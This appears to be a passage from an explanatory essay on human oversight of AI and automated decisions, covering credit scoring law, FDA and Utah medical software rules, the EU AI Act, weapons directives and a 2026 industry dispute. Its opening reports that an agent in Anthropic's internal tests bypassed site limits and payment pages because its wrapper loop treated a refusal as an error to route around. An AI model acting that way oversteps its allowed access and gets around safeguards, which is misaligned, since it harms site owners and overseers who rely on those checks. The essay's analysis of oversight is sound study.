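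Such behaviour follows from how the wrapper program works. When a command fails, the loop returns the error to the model, which suggests another command. This is how the agent repaired the invoices. When a page requires payment, the wrapper passes the refusal to the model in the same way as a failed test. The loop then tries again unless the model treats the refusal as a reason to stop or another safeguard blocks the next command. With an advisory system, a person would have seen that payment was required and decided whether to pay, ask permission or give up.

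*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. Anthropic thought that clearer test instructions about which sites and actions were allowed might have prevented some failures. But it accepted that real users give vague instructions every day, so it also relies on further training and on classifiers that check the agent's actions.

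Cutting the connection protects outside websites from the company's tests but makes those tests less like real use. It doesn't limit the agents that customers have already connected to the internet, where a vague request and a blocked page can lead to the same behaviour.

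## Laws and proposals that keep the last step with a person

Anthropic chose for itself when to cut its agents off from the internet, and most companies can also decide for themselves whether their software needs a person's approval before it acts. The law limits that freedom in lending, medicine, war and a few other fields. Lawmakers have to define where advice ends and a decision begins, which is difficult when people nearly always follow the advice.

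### When a credit score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan is a standard example. Software may still make such decisions when a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the result.

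SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score that estimates how likely someone is to repay. A bank turned down a loan applicant, known in the case as OQ, after receiving a poor score. When OQ asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

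The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, rejected this argument in December 2023. It ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the result. As the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, the judges relied on the German court's statement that a poor score led banks to refuse applicants "in almost all cases".

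The judges also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court calling this a "lacuna in legal protection".

SCHUFA's software could not refuse anyone a loan, so it was advisory if judged by what it was connected to. The court instead looked at how people used its scores. That seems the better test for protecting borrowers, since a bank employee who could overrule the score but never does so does not help an applicant.

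Under the ruling, agencies can still sell scores and banks can still use them. The law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. But the exceptions remain, and according to the National Law Review, the court left it to the German judges to decide whether German law contained a valid one.

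A bank can also treat a score as advice by having its staff weigh it against other information, though an outsider may struggle to tell whether they do. Two banks might each refuse 95 of every 100 applicants with poor scores. Staff at the first look into each case and find good reasons to lend to five people. Staff at the second refuse everyone until a manager asks for a few exceptions. The refusal rates are the same, but only the first bank has a useful human check. The second could strengthen its legal position by overruling more scores at random, which would make its lending worse.

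### Britain's looser rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22, with effect from 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards.

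The restriction now covers only significant decisions based entirely or partly on special category data, as Chambers' *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* explains. This category includes information about health, ethnic origin and religion. A company can let software make other significant decisions alone, but it must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

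A British lender's software can therefore refuse a loan based on income and payment records before anyone looks at the application. A person reviews the refusal only if the applicant asks, much as with content moderation. An applicant who accepts a mistaken refusal and borrows elsewhere at a higher rate never gets that review.

The Act doesn't specify how much involvement is "meaningful". Ministers can settle this by regulation for particular kinds of case, and on 31 March 2026 the UK's data protection regulator began consulting on new guidance. The SCHUFA ruling doesn't bind British courts, although they may take it into account. A lender whose staff approve every score without reading it would probably fail a serious test of meaningful involvement, but the new rules would often then require it only to offer the safeguards.

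### Medical advice that a doctor can review

American law also treats some medical software more lightly if it leaves the decision to a professional. In 2016 Congress exempted certain advisory programs from regulation as medical devices. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions a program must meet:

- It does not analyse medical images, laboratory test signals or patterns such as a heart trace.
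- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that the maker describe in plain language how it developed and tested the program, which patients the data came from and how well the program did in clinical studies. The program should also point out missing or doubtful information about the patient. The FDA excludes software for urgent decisions, because a professional probably wouldn't have time to review the reasons.

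The agency has relaxed its reading of the third condition, under which a program should offer options rather than a single directive. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. Its examples show how a small change to a program can bring it back under regulation:

| FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | FDA continues to regulate as a device |
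|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Recommends a course of care for chronic low back pain | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings from a scan | Analyses the scan itself |

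The FDA issued a first version of its revised guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger call this unusual for such substantial changes in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). The agency's head said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical, as the law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

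A company can still sell a program that fails the test if it follows the rules for medical devices, as the maker of the eye-screening software did. The exemption encourages companies to leave the last step to a doctor, because they can then reach the market more cheaply.

The exemption's weakness is that it depends on what the software is designed to let a doctor do. The maker doesn't have to show that doctors read the explanation, or that reading it helps them catch errors. In the skin disease study, doctors could read the texts the software cited, but they gave up correct answers more often when they thought a text supported a wrong answer.

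### Utah's trial of automatic prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah allowed software to take the last step in a narrow area of medicine when it agreed to let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. The state promised not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company kept to a contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a paper from Stanford University.

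The contract covers about 190 common drugs, which a licensed professional must already have prescribed. Each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the software from issuing new prescriptions, changing a treatment or handling controlled or addictive drugs.

A patient confirms their identity on a website and answers questions about their medical history. The software looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise it transfers the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors.

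Utah planned to withdraw the human check in stages. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for doctors to review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* later reported that the second phase would check 10% of cases and the third a random sample. Seven months after the launch, the trial was still in its first phase, and a doctor still had to authorise every renewal even though Utah had given the software permission to act.

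In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor looked at the rest. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate. For every 1,000 requests, this works out roughly as follows:

| Software's recommendation | Doctors' response | Requests |
|---|---|---|
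| Renew | First doctor agrees | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second doctor agrees | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agrees on the information available | 22 |
| Refer to a doctor | Doctor agrees | 193 |
| Refer to a doctor | Doctor considers this overly cautious | 87 |

The 22 renewals that neither doctor supported weren't necessarily dangerous, since the doctors may only have wanted more information. But if doctors later check a random tenth of cases, they will see only about two of the 22. Doctronic can adjust the software to approve more requests, which would reduce the 87 unnecessary referrals but might lead to more doubtful renewals.

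The 97% figure is probably too high. The second doctor saw only renewals that the first had questioned, so this review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. The reviewers also work for Doctronic, some may have approved renewals without looking closely, and the sample was small. Utah has started an independent review. After about three months, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents.

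In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had learned of the agreement only after the state signed it, asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports the concerns of the board's head, the family doctor Alan Smith. Blood thinners on the list can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, and Smith often finds after six months that a patient's condition has changed. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out in its reply that a doctor was reviewing every refill. The trial continued, but the organisers removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

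Federal law might still apply. Under the FDA's guidance, software that makes recommendations to patients is a device, but Doctronic's executives consider their system part of medical practice, which the states regulate. The executives would not tell Perrone whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The agency has taken a hands-off approach, so for now the contract with Utah sets the limits in practice. By October, Utah was running pilots with three more companies, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

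### Oversight rules for high-risk AI and weapons

The EU's AI Act is broader than the rules on lending and medicine. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and border control. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, overrule it and stop the system.

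These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. A recruitment program could reject thousands of applicants on its own as long as someone could monitor it, reverse its decisions and switch it off. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control, where a mistaken match could lead to an arrest.

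The US military's rule is even less specific. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them.

The directive doesn't define "appropriate". A commander might exercise judgement by approving each target, or only by choosing the area and time in which a weapon can search for targets on its own. In the second case, no person is in a position to notice that a particular vehicle is an ambulance.

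A US Defense Department directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, including whether they have been tested realistically. The directive exempts some systems, such as those that defend bases and ships against missiles under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military urgently needs a weapon. The directive would stop an officer from fielding an untested autonomous weapon on their own initiative, but a government that wanted such weapons could approve them.

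### Proposals to restrict autonomous AI

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face, proposes a stricter limit. It ranks systems by how much control the model has over the program around it. At the lowest level, the model only produces output. At the next levels, it chooses between paths through the program, then which functions to run, then whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. The paper argues that the risks to people grow with each level, and that developers should not build agents that can write and run code beyond limits set in advance.

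Supporters of keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons cite a false alarm from 1980, when American warning systems appeared to show a large Soviet missile attack. Officers compared the warning with other sensors and found it was wrong. An agent with authority to respond might have started a war. This is a strong argument for human control of nuclear weapons, but a weaker one for human control of a program that fixes invoices, because a test can reveal a mistake and the owner can undo it.

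Which agents the proposal would ban depends on what counts as a limit set in advance. Coding agents already write and run new code, usually with restrictions on which files and websites they can reach. If those restrictions count, the proposal would not affect most commercial agents. Otherwise, it would ban one of the most widely used kinds of AI agent.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He wants developers to build "Tool AI", which may have one or two of these properties but not all three. A self-driving car would qualify because it does only one thing, even though it takes the last step itself.

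Aguirre proposes limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, along with strict legal liability for anyone who builds a system combining all three properties. The limits are relatively easy to enforce because advanced chips are scarce and come from a few companies, but they would also restrict a very large model that only gave advice. Liability addresses autonomy more directly. It is harder to apply when one company sells a capable chatbot and a customer connects it to a wrapper program, because it is unclear which of them built the agent.

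In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would ban artificial superintelligence outright. It has not become law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules, and individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

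The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" characteristics, defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first, as quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to circumvent restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors' press release attributed both abilities to existing models, so Reason argues that the bill would outlaw AI already in use.

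That reading looks right, at least for leading models. It also means the bill wouldn't protect software that only advises people, because its main test is what a system can do. A very capable system that only answered questions would be illegal, and so would Bengio's predictor if it became as broadly capable as its designers hope. This follows from the view that such systems are dangerous even as advisers. Someone who thinks the danger comes mainly from letting software take the last step would want a narrower law.

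Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. This would come closer to regulating an activity, though *Reason* notes that the existing bill uses the term without defining it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also opposes the broader ban. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he supports an AI agency and might accept a pause lasting years, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far.

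On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact has no agreed text yet, so it does not restrict any system. "Human oversight" could mean that a person must approve every action, or only that a person can switch the system off. Nine months before Burnham's call, Britain had made it easier for software to decide on loans without a person.

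### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

Burnham's call came five days after the heads of AI companies began arguing in public. On 25 November, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believed people would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars. They say it makes sense for people to drive less once statistics show that software drives more safely.

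Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February 2026 Amodei had said that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The same month he argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first. But he had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

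Executives at rival companies objected to handing control to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month, Sam Altman of OpenAI had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, even if autocratic or automated government were more efficient. In his view, the report did not distinguish AI governing society from AI completing a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "AI should be just a tool" without changing what they build. Constantin's *Amodei says he does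 not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) reported that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, agreed with that criticism. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks.

A single taxi journey is clearly a task and a new law is clearly an act of government, but software that completes the same task millions of times is harder to classify. Its decisions can together work like a policy even if nobody has given it formal authority. SCHUFA calculates one credit score at a time, but together its scores help determine who in Germany can borrow.

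Amodei's criticism of his rivals also has some force, because OpenAI and Meta sell agents that act through their users' accounts. Amodei wants meaningful human supervision when AI helps build its successors, which is compatible with Altman's call for international oversight. In the published exchange, neither side proposed that a person approve each action an agent takes, so their dispute was much less about the last step than their language suggested.

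### Ben Green's criticism and the replies

Most of these rules assume that a person can correct the software. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, questioned this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from around the world and found that they relied on people to oversee algorithms, which experiments suggested people did poorly. Later research on doctors and on users of coding agents has added to this concern.

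Green's second objection is that a weak check can be worse than none, because it makes a flawed system acceptable. An agency that could not justify letting software decide alone can adopt the software by promising that an official will have the final say. If something goes wrong, the agency and the software's maker can blame that official.

In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consult COMPAS when sentencing, even though the maker of this commercial program, which estimates the risk of reoffending, kept its method secret. The court required written warnings about the program's limits and said the score must not determine the sentence. It relied on judges to give the score the right weight but had no evidence that the warnings would help them do so.

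When Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the trial, the state cited the doctors' review of every refill, although the trial is meant to remove most of that review. The review protects patients for now if the doctors catch mistakes, but the board can learn much less from it about how safe the software will be once most refills go unreviewed.

Green would make an agency first show that software is appropriate for the decision, and then produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could review the plan and reject it before the agency adopted it. This would put the burden on the agency rather than on an official who has a few minutes for each case.

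In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price describe several reasons to involve a person besides catching errors, such as treating people with dignity, justifying a decision and slowing a process down. A bank employee who is no better than the score at predicting repayment can still listen to an applicant and explain the refusal. These are good reasons for a right to speak to someone, but weaker support for a claim that the decision is safe. Crootof and her colleagues want lawmakers to specify which role a person is meant to play and to give that person the means to do it.

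Johann Laux, a researcher at Oxford, accepts that overseers can be incompetent or biased but thinks institutions can compensate. His *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) suggests treating overseers as democracies treat officials, with limited powers, fixed terms, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. These checks could make Article 14 more effective, but they cost money and take time, which would be easier to justify for border control than for ordinary loan applications.

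Another difficulty for Green is that rejecting a flawed system leaves the existing process in place, which may be worse. Patients who can't get an appointment sometimes go without their medicine. Utah's software should therefore be compared with what happens to these patients now, as well as with a perfect doctor. Green's demand for evidence still applies to that comparison, and Utah had no robust evidence of benefits when it reported on the trial after three months.

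Utah could also measure how well the doctors' review works before reducing it. The state could add fictitious requests that a doctor ought to refuse, such as a blood thinner for a patient with a new ulcer, and count how many the doctors stop. Anthropic tested its users similarly with planted commands. If the doctors stopped most of these requests and the software did not, Utah would have good reason to keep the doctors' review.
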